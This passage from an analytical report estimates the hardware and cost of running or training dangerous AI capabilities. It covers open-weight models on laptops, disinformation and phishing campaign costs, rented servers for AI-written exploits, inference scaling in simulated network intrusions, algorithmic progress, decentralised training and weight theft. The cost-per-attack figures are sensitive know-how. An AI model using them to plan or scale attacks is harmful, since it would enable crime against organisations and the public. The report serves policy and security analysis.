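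Epoch's data end in August 2025, and that December its *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* restated the result as a lag of a year or less. The closest 2026 counterpart, *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, reports that the score of the best open model that could run on a laptop doubled every 10.7 months, reaching 47 in May 2026 with DeepSeek V4 Flash, the 284-billion-parameter model. The hardware barely changed over that time. The article does not measure how far these models lag the frontier, and its laptop is expensive. At 4 bits the model takes 142 GB, so a laptop with 128 GB of memory could hold it only if its weights were rounded further.

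Extending these trends to the present gives different forecasts of when a model that runs on one gaming card will match GLM-5.2's test scores. CAISI's comparison puts GLM-5.2 level with a frontier model from December 2025, so if Epoch's lag still holds, the smaller model should arrive between June and December 2026. If the number of parameters needed halves every three and a half months, going from GLM-5.2's 744 billion to 30 billion would take about 16 months from its release, or until October 2027. That date is probably too late, since a model smaller than GLM-5.2 might have been able to reach the same level when it was released.

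### Harms within reach of small models

Small models can be useful for some crimes without matching the frontier. To estimate the hardware needed for campaigns of disinformation, phishing, voice cloning and faked images, Puri ran text, image and audio models on a V100 and recorded how much arithmetic and memory traffic each kind of output took. He then added up the outputs that a campaign would need. His historical cases included an email fraud that cost a company millions of dollars and a network of automated accounts that made some 50,000 to 100,000 posts about Brexit.

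Puri did not know exactly how large a model an attacker would use, how sharp the images would be or how long the voice messages would last. He therefore repeated the calculation with many different values and took the range that covered the middle 90 per cent of the results. For every campaign, a single V100 or Apple M2 Ultra could handle much of that range, and neither chip was subject to US export controls.

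The bandwidth formula gives a quick check of the Brexit result. A 7-billion-parameter model at 16 bits takes up 14 GB, and a V100 reads about 900 GB per second, so the chip can generate up to 64 tokens per second. At that speed, a campaign of 100,000 posts of 50 tokens each would take about 22 hours.

The hardware estimate is therefore solid, but it is less certain that the output would work. Puri cites an experiment in which open models of only 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group. In another, people could spot faces generated by a model of under a billion parameters only about 60 per cent of the time, not much better than guessing. Both experiments tested single messages or images, not whole campaigns.

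Puri's evidence about shrinking models is also older than the paper's date of January 2026 suggests. The tenfold fall he reports came from a leaderboard that, according to Epoch, closed in February 2025. No model on it scored above 52 per cent on average, so it provides little evidence about the models that governments now worry about most.

Puri also measured some ordinary jobs, such as predicting protein structures, transcribing calls and training product recommendation systems. Each took more computation than any of the campaigns, so a rule strict enough to deny attackers the hardware for a campaign would also stop much legitimate research and business.

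### Buying, renting and the cost of a large job

The most capable open-weight models are still far too large for one gaming graphics card. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* argues that their size may be the biggest obstacle for a would-be attacker. The article responds to a report in which Anthropic had GLM-5.3 write complete attacks on Google Chrome. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 runs, compared with 56 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but Tom's Hardware reports that CAISI also found GLM-5.3's ability to automate such attacks similar to that of Mythos.

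Tom's Hardware estimates that a server with eight H200s costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. It says the weights take 306 GB of memory at 8 bits, which cannot be right for a model of this size and is close to what GLM-5.3 Flash would need. But its bandwidth requirement of 4,000 GB per second for 100 tokens per second agrees with the formula, at 40 GB per token. One H200 has enough bandwidth for that, so the other seven are needed mainly to hold the weights.

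The server can be rented instead of bought. Tom's Hardware found a rental price of $3.79 per hour for one H200, or about $30 for eight. It calculates that generating 100 million tokens at 100 tokens per second would take eleven and a half days and cost $8,422. That is a small expense for a criminal group that hopes to extort millions, though a large one for a teenager. The estimate is high because it assumes that the server generates one token at a time, at about a tenth of its ideal speed.

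| How to process 100 million tokens | Speed | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented server, Tom's Hardware's estimate | 100 tokens/s | 11.6 days | $8,422 |
| Rented server, ideal speed at 8 bits | 960 tokens/s | 29 hours | $877 |
| Rented server, 256 attempts side by side, ideal | 13,000 tokens/s | 2 hours | $64 |
| 512 GB workstation, ideal speed at 4 bits | 41 tokens/s | 28 days | about $9,500 to buy in 2025 |
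| Z.ai's own service, AISI's estimate for GLM-5.2 | not stated | not stated | $46 |

The last row counts tokens differently. AISI's figure covers all the tokens used in an attempt, including text the model reads, which is cheaper to process. A hosting company can also keep its chips busy by serving many customers at once. An attacker who rents a private server pays for idle time, so the real cost of a single long intrusion probably lies between the first two rows. A search for flaws in hundreds of separate programs is easy to split into parallel attempts, so its cost could be closer to the third row.

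Smaller models weaken the objection further. Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3 Flash combined several known flaws into a working attack using $20.40 of tokens, which Tom's Hardware estimates is 100 to 300 million tokens. Generating all of them would take the workstation 13 to 38 days at its ideal speed. Much of the total was presumably input, so the actual job might take considerably less time.

A workstation is slower than a rented server, but once its owner has downloaded the weights, it can run the model without an internet connection or anyone else's permission. A server rental company has an account for the customer and can cut off the customer's access.

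## When running a model well takes much more computation

The running times given so far assume a job of a fixed size, such as 100 million tokens. But the owner of a model can let it work on a task for much longer, which improves the results on many tasks without changing the weights. This is called inference scaling. If a model's most dangerous abilities appear only when it uses a hundred times the usual computation, someone with a copy of the weights and one workstation may be unable to use those abilities. This is the most serious challenge to the idea that a dangerous model takes a lot of hardware to create but little to run.

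### How more computation improves the result

A language model does about the same amount of arithmetic for every token, however hard the question is, so it can do more work on a problem only by writing more tokens. Developers use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models to write long reasoning before they answer. The model can try an approach, find an error and start again, and each intermediate result becomes part of the text it works from. A 500-token answer from GLM-5 takes 4 × 10^13 FLOP. If the model first writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning, the total is about a hundred times as much.

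OpenAI published a chart of this effect when it announced o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), the chart shows that a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised o1's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, from around 20 to around 80 per cent.

Another method is to run the model many times on one problem and keep an answer that works. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At 1 per cent per attempt, 100 attempts give a 63 per cent chance and 300 give 95 per cent. The method needs a reliable way to recognise a correct answer. Someone writing an attack on a program can try each version on a test machine, but someone asking for a medical diagnosis would have to guess which of the 100 answers was right. The formula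 overestimates the chance of success when a model misunderstands the problem and fails in the same way every time.

Agents use extra computation by working for longer. The model issues a command, reads the result and chooses the next command, sometimes thousands of times. When the history becomes too long for the model's context, software replaces the older part with the model's own summary of it. A model whose context holds only 200,000 tokens can therefore complete a run of 100 million tokens.

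*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested these methods at AISI. In the main experiment, six models from Anthropic and OpenAI received far more tokens than usual, had their long histories summarised, and could give up to 999 answers per run. The table shows the average gain from raising the budget from the largest that evaluators typically use to the largest in the experiment.

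| Test | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
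| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two software tests were unlikely to show much effect, because their typical budgets were already large and the experiment less than doubled them. The HealthBench result is more informative, because using 625 times as many tokens made almost no difference. The FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems, and the gain varied greatly between models.

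Feedback mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam. Repeated answers raised the score by 25 points when the software reported whether each answer was correct, but by only 9 points when it did not. All these scores are also based on each run's best answer. On HealthBench, models often replaced a good answer with a worse one, so a user who took the last answer would have gotten worse results.

McFadyen and colleagues also asked whether a fixed number of tokens is better used on one long run or on ten shorter ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten runs raised the success rate from 42 to 61 per cent. On FrontierMath, the gain was under three points, and three of the newer models did worse with ten runs than with one.

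This matters for hardware because the eight-GPU server's ideal speed is 13,000 tokens per second across 256 attempts but only 960 in a single run. If the newest models do their best work in one long run, their owner has to accept the slower speed.

### Exchange rates between training and inference

In a 2023 report for Epoch AI, Villalobos and Atkinson estimated how much training compute extra inference can replace. They studied five techniques and concluded that each can typically cut either training or inference compute about tenfold while increasing the other by somewhat more. For AlphaCode, a system that wrote many candidate programs and tested them, about 32 times as much inference could make up for a tenfold cut in training. Where answers are easy to check and failure does no harm, they thought a million times as much inference might make up for a thousandfold cut in training. They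 expected few economically important tasks to meet those conditions, but named hacking as a possible one.

The Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, draws on that report. He estimates that ten times as much inference on a task can improve performance as much as 3 to 10 times as much pre-training. An earlier version of his essay, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), turns this range into a rule of thumb. It counts in orders of magnitude, each of which is a factor of ten:

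Effective orders of magnitude = orders of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of extra inference

If a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times the normal inference compute on a task, that adds four orders of magnitude, and the rule gives 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. The model should perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10^27. It could therefore match models above a legal compute threshold while its own training compute stays below it. The ends of Ord's range correspond to replacing 0.7 with about 0.5 or 1, which would give 10^26 or 10^28 FLOP.

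Using 100 times as much inference compute would improve GLM-5 about as much as using 25 times as much pre-training compute, which would be 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP instead of 6.84 × 10^24. To match a model with ten times its training compute, GLM-5 would need about 27 times as much inference compute.

Ord proposed a different rate for reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's o1 chart, 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised the AIME score from about 33 to 66 per cent, roughly half the improvement from 100 times as much inference. He concluded that matching a hundredfold increase in inference would take about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Epoch AI doubts this figure because the chart has few points and no numbers on its compute axes. It also notes that training methods have probably improved since, and that in one published comparison a better method more than doubled the rate of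 improvement.

The 2026 evidence supports the form of Ord's rule better than its figure of 0.7. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI's study with the security company Irregular, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, which is a reason to count inference in orders of magnitude. About 8 per cent of AISI's tasks were solvable only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. However, measuring the 0.7 would require comparing models trained in the same way with different amounts of compute, and none of these studies did that. On HealthBench, the correct figure appears to be close to zero.

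The rule also treats training and inference as separate amounts to be added together. AISI and Irregular found that models from November 2025 onwards could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual inference budget, while older models gained less. Better training therefore seems to increase what a model can do with extra inference. Ord partly allows for this, acknowledging that many methods plateau and that a GPT-4-level model might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase in inference.

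### What a thief still has to pay for

Ord uses inference scaling to argue that weights are becoming less valuable to steal. His argument has four premises:

1. The training compute of leading models levels off, and further progress comes from using more inference on each task.
2. Whoever runs a model has to pay for that inference again with every task.
3. For anyone who uses the model on a large scale, inference costs much more than training did.
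4. A thief avoids the cost of training but not the cost of inference.

If training compute stays at about GPT-5's level while inference compute per task grows a hundredfold, a thief would get a model that took about as much compute to train as before but needs far more to use. An open-weight model that needs this much inference would also be less attractive to its users, and less worrying as a source of dangerous capabilities, than an equally capable model that needs little. Inference scaling would also limit how many copies can work at once. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents based on frontier models. If each agent needed a hundred times the hardware, the range would fall to between 330,000 and 1.7 million.

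The third premise does not hold for someone who wants only a few results. Generating 10 billion tokens with GLM-5, a hundred times as many as in the earlier job, takes 8 × 10^20 FLOP, still only about 1/8,550 of the pre-training computation. The 512 GB workstation would need almost eight years at its ideal speed. A rented eight-GPU server would take four months and cost about $88,000 for a single run, or nine days and $6,400 if the job divides into 256 parallel attempts. The larger job is therefore out of reach for the owner of one workstation, but a well-funded criminal group could afford it.

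For such a group, inference scaling can make stolen weights more useful. If enough inference lets a weaker model do what only a stronger one could before, more of the models in circulation become dangerous. Ord recognised this in the October 2025 version of his essay, giving the example of someone seeking the information needed to obtain chemical or biological weapons. In that version he also claimed only that inference scaling "somewhat" reduces the value of securing weights, a qualification missing from the February version.

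The first premise is uncertain too, because developers can use the extra inference during training instead. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It started with a network that evaluated positions and suggested moves without looking ahead. DeepMind made the network much stronger by combining it with a search that ran it thousands of times to explore possible continuations. Two copies of this slow, strong player played 25,000 games against each other, and DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves the search selected and the eventual winner. The improved network could then guide a better search, and DeepMind repeated the process.

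Each cycle took a lot of inference, but the resulting network needed no more computation per position than the original. If language-model developers can do the same, the finished model will take little computation to run, and a thief will get the full benefit of the inference used to make it. There are signs that developers already do some of this. Ord cites reports that OpenAI may have trained o3 on the output of many runs of o1, and that xAI used roughly as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training when it made Grok 4.

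Language models differ from AlphaGo Zero, though. Epoch AI agrees with Ord that reinforcement learning helps language models largely by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs. A model trained this way may use little computation per token and still need many tokens for each hard task.

### Tokens and progress in a simulated cyberattack

The Last Ones is AISI's simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attacker starts with access to one part of the network and needs 32 steps to take over the network. AISI plotted how far models got against the number of tokens they had used, up to the limit of 100 million.

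In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps of an attack and finished all of it in 3 of 10 runs. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. Both had the same number of tokens, so the difference came from the models. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the token limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more tokens.

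AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished the attack in 6 of 10 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. McFadyen and colleagues analysed five models and found that three were still improving at 100 million tokens. The later version of Mythos Preview had levelled off near the top, and the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 much lower, probably because it lacked the ability to go further.

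The open-weight models also reached limits that more tokens did not overcome. GLM-5.2 needed slightly fewer tokens than any other model to reach step 7, and it kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. AISI cannot tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for a particular step or the ability to keep a long plan on track. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5.

AISI estimated the cost of a 100-million-token run in July 2026:

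| Model | Weights | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | closed | about $85 |
| GLM-5.2 | open | about $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | open | $1.19 |

One run of Opus costs as much as 71 runs of V4-Pro. The extra runs would help if V4-Pro sometimes completed the whole attack by luck, but not if it always got stuck at the same point. Cost per success is therefore a better measure than cost per run. Irregular calculates it by dividing the cost of all attempts by the number that succeed. At $85 per run, a model that succeeded as often as the first version of Mythos Preview would cost about $283 per completed attack. The cost per success is high when the budget is too small for any run to finish, and it rises again when hopeless runs continue for too long.

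These are the developers' advertised prices, which may include a profit or a subsidy, not the cost of owning or renting a machine. AISI ran the open-weight models through other companies and warns that the real cost of the computation may differ from these prices. Running GLM-5.2 on a private server that sits partly idle could cost many times the estimated $46.

These costs also don't cover everything a real attack would involve. The simulated network has no active defenders, and the models face no penalty for setting off alarms. A model that has to stay hidden might need more tokens, or it might fail no matter how many it has.

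### Whether the extra cost lasts

Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, examined how the cost of a task grows with its length, using a chart from METR, a non-profit that measures AI agents by how long their tasks take human experts. For GPT-5, the chart showed costs of about $13 per hour of human work on 45-minute tasks and $120 per hour on two-hour tasks. A two-hour task thus cost about $240 and a 45-minute task about $10, roughly 25 times as much for less than three times the work. Ord cautions that METR only estimated the prices for OpenAI's models, and that these estimates may be several times too high.

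A model's bill can grow because it is doing more work, even if it is no less efficient. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, a post from Redwood Research, points out that people also charge more for longer jobs. A model that uses twice as many tokens for twice as much work costs the same share of a human's wage as before. The post counts only a rise in that share as inference scaling. It suggests that most progress in 2025 came from models completing larger tasks at a similar share, but its graphs use made-up data to illustrate the idea.

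The Last Ones would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours, so an $85 run costs about $4 per hour of human work. Even if several runs fail for each one that succeeds, the cost is still far below the $120 an hour for a software engineer in METR's chart. The run therefore seems to use 100 million tokens more because the attack is long than because the model is inefficient. An attacker needs the hardware either way, but a cost that grows in line with the work is easier to predict and afford.

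*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) combined test results with token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 to calculate the price of running a whole test, including the extra tokens that reasoning models write. Among the models that offered the best value, the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. Over the same period, the price of running the newest frontier models on these tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer.

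Both trends can be true because the price of using the best available model can rise each year while the price of a fixed level of capability falls. On GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science test, Gundlach and colleagues linked about half of the progress to higher spending on inference. The link was much weaker for mathematics and software engineering, though they had only 21 price observations for the software test.

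Much of Epoch AI's reply to Ord relies on the price of a given capability falling over time. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27 per cent on FrontierMath, and in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each GPT-5.2 token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, equivalent to about fivefold in a year. A task that cost $50,000 at first would cost $500 two years later if costs fell tenfold a year, and $2,000 if they fell fivefold a year.

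Epoch AI gives reasons the decline might slow. Models below a certain size may never become good general agents, and models trained on the outputs of larger ones seem more brittle than their test scores suggest.

Prices also fall for reasons that do not help someone who already owns a machine, such as competition between sellers and cheaper new chips. After removing these effects, Gundlach and colleagues attribute a price reduction of about threefold a year to better algorithms, in which they include better training data and smaller models that match larger ones. If that rate applied to long cyber tasks, a job that now takes the 512 GB workstation 28 days would take about nine days next year and three the year after. The owner would have to wait for someone to release the better models.

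The strongest closed models already do some long cyber tasks with few tokens. AISI reports that Mythos Preview, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, solved on every attempt all six tasks that it estimates would take a human expert more than eight hours each. These self-contained exercises are easier to specify than an attack on a whole network. But if an open-weight model of GLM-5's size became equally efficient, the workstation could generate 2.5 million tokens in about 17 hours.

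## The smallest cluster that can create a given capability

A workstation owner who is waiting for a better model depends on somebody else to train and release one. Anyone who cannot get a suitable model from others has to create it, and the amount of hardware needed depends on whether someone has already shown how to do it.

### Creating a capability first, and creating it again

The first developer to reach a capability has to find out which methods work. Going by Denain and Wu's figures, this research costs three to nine times as much as the final training run. A later developer knows that the goal is reachable, can skip much of this research, and can buy faster chips.

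Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, built a simple model of how capabilities spread under these conditions. In their model, money buys operations, and operations buy performance, such as accuracy on a test:

Performance = f_a(f_h(spending))

The function f_h gives the number of operations a budget buys at current chip prices, and f_a gives the performance those operations achieve with current methods. Both improve over time, which has two effects:

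- **Access effect:** a fixed level of performance costs less to reach, so more developers can reach it.
- **Performance effect:** a fixed budget buys higher performance, so every developer can go further than before.

The access effect can be large. Training a program that correctly classified 93 per cent of the images in ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP to create with this year's methods, and the requirement then falls sixfold a year. A large developer with a compute budget of 10^26 FLOP gets the capability now. A mid-sized company with 10^25 FLOP gets it after about 15 months, and a small group with 10^23 FLOP after nearly four years. By then, the large developer's unchanged budget achieves as much as 10^29 FLOP would have at the start, and it may well have found a second dangerous capability that neither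 of the others can reach yet.

In reality, the largest compute budgets grow too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about fivefold a year. At that pace, the large developer would be using about 500 times its original compute by the time the small group caught up with its first discovery. Heim used this reasoning in 2023 when he told Wiblin that big developers would stay ahead of home computers. The pace may not last, though. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that models had recently improved without much growth in training compute.

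Pilz and colleagues hope that the leaders can use their advantage for defence, for instance by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. That requires the leaders to notice the capability in time, and Pilz and colleagues warn that some capabilities may be discovered only after a model is widely available. Defence may also be harder than attack. For example, even a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one.

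They expect most dangerous capabilities to appear first in large general-purpose models, but they make an exception for some specialised models that need little compute, which matters for biological risk. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about 10^20 FLOP to train. The eight-GPU server from the earlier examples could do that much computation in under nine hours, so there was never a period when only large clusters could create a capability that needs this little training compute.

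### Three estimates of how fast the requirement falls

The sixfold rate in the example is one of several competing estimates, and they differ enormously.

The best-known estimate, about threefold a year, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and considered only pre-training. After an update to the data, Epoch AI gives the estimate's 95 per cent confidence interval as 1.5 to 64 times a year.

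Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about sixfold. They first combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, C, for each model. They then assumed that C depends on training compute F in this way:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k is how much a model gains from more compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. The estimate of k comes from comparing models within each of three Llama families from Meta, because models in a family share a recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed score fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 5.9.

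The result is very sensitive to k. Using only the Llama 2 models gives a fourfold fall per year, while using only the Llama 3.1 models gives a twentyfold fall. Including statistical uncertainty, the range is from no fall to a fiftyfold fall.

In December 2025 a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, used a more direct method to estimate how fast the training compute needed for a given capability falls. For each of several scores on a combined benchmark, the researcher found the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model that had done so, and fitted a line to those records. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold a year on a weighted average of the lines.

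This method doesn't require a theory of how compute produces capability, but each line is based on only a handful of models. Epoch AI illustrates the risk with GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the training compute. If that monthly rate continued for a year, the training compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million.

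### Why the estimates differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what each estimate includes. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded models they knew were distilled from stronger ones, while the MIRI estimate included them. Distillation can save a great deal of compute. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example, which kept 97 per cent of the abilities of the model it learned from and took 3 per cent as much compute to train, not counting the compute used to train the original model.

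The MIRI estimate also includes scores that reasoning models reach by writing long answers, so part of the fall in training compute is a shift to inference compute.

The 16-to-60 range is best read as how fast a latecomer can catch up when stronger models already exist and it can learn from their outputs. A group without such help should expect slower progress. Even estimates that agree may measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses three estimates of roughly three- or fourfold a year and notes that two concern training and one concerns inference.

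The rate may also depend on the size of the training run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared how much compute small networks needed when trained with old and new methods. Most of the improvements they tested saved less than half the compute. The big exception was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over the older LSTM design grew with scale. Epoch AI interprets their results as showing an advantage of about 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

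At small scales, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues could account for a total gain of less than 100-fold, whereas the threefold-a-year estimate implies about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They conclude that large developers have gained much more from better methods than small ones have. If so, the compute required for a fixed capability should fall more slowly as it shrinks, because each new method then applies to a smaller run. The evidence for this is thin at the sizes relevant here, since the experiments stopped around 10^18 FLOP and the figures for larger runs are extrapolations.

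An experiment from September 2026 also found slow progress in small training runs. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han took one model recipe and one public text collection from each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models with every combination of the two. At 10^19 FLOP, the compute needed to reach a given score fell by a factor of only 1.57 a year. Better data contributed about three times as much as better model design.

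Patel and Han give several reasons why this figure is lower than the others. Their test used fairly easy questions, they did no post-training, and they did not use text written by other models. Some of the design improvements are also meant to keep very large training runs from breaking down, which does not help a small run.

Anson Ho was first author on the papers behind both the threefold and the sixfold estimates. In the Epoch AI article, Ho's personal best guess is tenfold a year with post-training included, and the 80 per cent interval is 2 to 50.

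### From 10^26 FLOP to one server

At the useful speed assumed earlier, the eight-GPU server does 3.2 × 10^15 operations per second, or about 10^23 in a year. If a capability takes 10^26 FLOP to create today, about 15 times the compute used to pre-train GLM-5, that requirement would have to fall by a factor of 1,000 before the server could create the capability in a year. The wait in years is log(1,000) ÷ log(the factor by which the requirement falls each year).

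The last column of the table also accounts for better chips. It shows the wait for a newer server at the same price, based on a finding cited by Pilz and colleagues that GPU computation per dollar doubles about every two years.

| Estimate | Fall per year | Wait, same server | Wait, newer server at the same price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, small runs | 1.57× | 15 years | 8.7 years |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3× | 6.3 years | 4.8 years |
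| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6× | 3.9 years | 3.2 years |
| MIRI researcher, median | 16× | 2.5 years | 2.2 years |
| MIRI researcher, weighted average | 60× | 1.7 years | 1.6 years |

The uncertainty within each estimate is as large as the differences between them. The threefold rate has a confidence interval of 1.5 to 64, which gives a wait on the same server of 17 years at the low end and 20 months at the high end.

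*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) quotes a projection from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that the cost of training to a fixed level of capability will fall about a thousandfold in five years. That is close to the 4.8 years in the threefold row. By this projection, training a model as good as the best of 2024 would cost about as much in 2029 as a family car.

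All the waits assume that the compute needed falls at a steady rate. If it fell sixfold a year down to 10^24 FLOP and only twofold a year below that, the wait on the same server would be 5.9 years instead of 3.9.

They also assume that a small enough model can have the capability. With 10^23 FLOP, the server could train a model with GLM-5's 40 billion active parameters on only 420 billion tokens, about ten per parameter. A more sensible choice would be 3 billion active parameters and 5.6 trillion tokens. Epoch AI considers it possible that models that small will never become good at long, independent work. If so, the requirement will stop falling before it reaches one server.

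### Spreading the training over many sites

A group without a large cluster might combine many small ones, but communication between them is an obstacle. In the simplest arrangement, every machine has a full copy of the model and processes its own share of each batch. The machines must then average their calculated weight changes before any of them can start the next batch.

For a model with 72 billion parameters, at two bytes each, that means sending about 144 GB. A data-centre link of 400 gigabits per second can send this in about three seconds, but a home connection that uploads 100 megabits per second would need more than three hours. *Decentralized Training Looms*, a blog post by Pluralis, a company that develops training over the internet, puts internet bandwidth at a hundredth to a thousandth of a data centre's.

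Developers have found ways to send much less data. In *Covenant-72B* (March 2026), participants' machines communicated infrequently and compressed each update more than 146-fold. At that ratio, 144 GB becomes about 1 GB, which the home connection could upload in 80 seconds. The model has 72 billion parameters, and its developers called the project the largest collaborative decentralised pre-training run at the time.

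*Agora* (2026) describes a different arrangement, in which each machine holds only some of the model's layers and passes its results to the machine that holds the next layers. A compression technique reduces this traffic about a hundredfold. In the public test, 330 contributors, most of them with consumer GPUs, spent 40 days training an 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens. Although machines kept failing, the model learned almost as well as it would have if trained in one place.

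The *Agora* run took 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP by the formula 6 × N × D. The eight-GPU server could do the same computation in 93 days, so the 330 contributors together supplied little more computing power than two such servers. GLM-5's pre-training took 265 times as much compute as the *Agora* run. If *Covenant-72B* uses all its weights, training it takes 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP per trillion tokens, so it would need about 16 trillion tokens to match GLM-5's pre-training compute.

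Decentralised training therefore reduces the hardware that each participant has to own, but not the total computation a capability requires. At the *Agora* run's pace per contributor, a run of 10^26 FLOP in six months would take about 280,000 contributors. A public project might conceivably recruit that many, but a secret one could not.

Hiding a cluster that one group owns is more plausible. The 2,200 GPUs that could pre-train GLM-5 in three months would fill 275 servers. Based on the power draw Sastry and colleagues give for a large cluster, each server would use about 10 kilowatts, excluding cooling, and a single server would not stand out in an ordinary office building. But one server does not have enough memory to train GLM-5, so servers at different sites would have to split the model between them, as in *Agora*, where the model had less than a fortieth as many total parameters. The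 group would also still have to buy 2,200 GPUs, and a seller could notice the purchase.

Few places can supply enough electricity for large companies' training runs, which gives these companies another reason to spread out their training. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* analyses a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Each site would use hundreds of megawatts, so this kind of decentralised training would not shrink the cluster or hide it.

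### Whether running becomes cheap before creating does

If these figures are roughly right, ordinary machines should be able to run a model with a given capability well before they can create one. Epoch AI compared models that run on gaming cards with frontier models and found a lag of 6 to 12 months.

The *Agora* run gives a rough idea of what one consumer GPU can do. Each contributor averaged about 2.3 × 10^13 useful operations per second, or 7 × 10^20 in a year. Starting from 10^26 FLOP, the training compute required would have to fall 140,000-fold before one such GPU could create the capability in a year. That would take nearly 11 years if the requirement fell threefold a year, 6.6 years if it fell sixfold and 2.9 years if it fell sixtyfold. A GPU working alone would lose less time to communication, but even if it ran three times as fast, the wait would be only about three months shorter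 at the sixtyfold rate.

Under every estimate, then, it becomes possible to run a model with a given capability on a gaming card at least about two years before it becomes possible to train one there. The estimated lag for running is the weakest part of this comparison because it is based on benchmarks, not on long cyberattacks or laboratory work. A dangerous skill might take much longer to fit on a gaming card, but no longer than it takes for training on that card to become possible, because a machine that can train a model can also run it.

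Running a model could still take more total computation than training it if a task needed enough inference. GLM-5 would have to process 85.5 trillion tokens on one task to use as much computation as its pre-training did, and no known attack comes close. But a group could train a weaker model and compensate with more inference. By Ord's rule of thumb, making up for a thousandfold cut in training compute takes about 19,000 times as much inference, so a 100-million-token job would need 1.9 trillion tokens. For the model with 3 billion active parameters, that job would take about a ninth of the computation used to train it, and a job ten times as long would take more than the training. Ord's rule is a rough guess even over much smaller ranges, so this shows only that inference could possibly exceed training.

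Running a model would also take more hardware than training it if the threat depended on a very large number of copies working at once. The eight-GPU server can run 256 copies of GLM-5 at once if their contexts are short, so 100,000 copies would take about 3,100 GPUs. Pre-training the model in three months would take about 2,200.

If the developer keeps the weights secure and nobody releases a comparable model, outsiders have to wait until they can afford to train one themselves, even if running it would take little hardware.

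## How a trained capability leaves the cluster

That wait could last for years, but it ends as soon as a developer publishes the weights or a thief copies them. A competitor can also train its own model on a closed model's answers, which passes on part of the capability without the weights.

### What a published model gives away

Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets the full result of its training for almost nothing. Pre-training GLM-5 takes about 4.75 million GPU-hours at the useful speed assumed earlier. Tom's Hardware found a similar chip renting for $3.79 an hour, and at that price the pre-training would cost about $18 million, not counting experiments or post-training. Downloading the 744 GB file takes 17 hours at 100 megabits per second.

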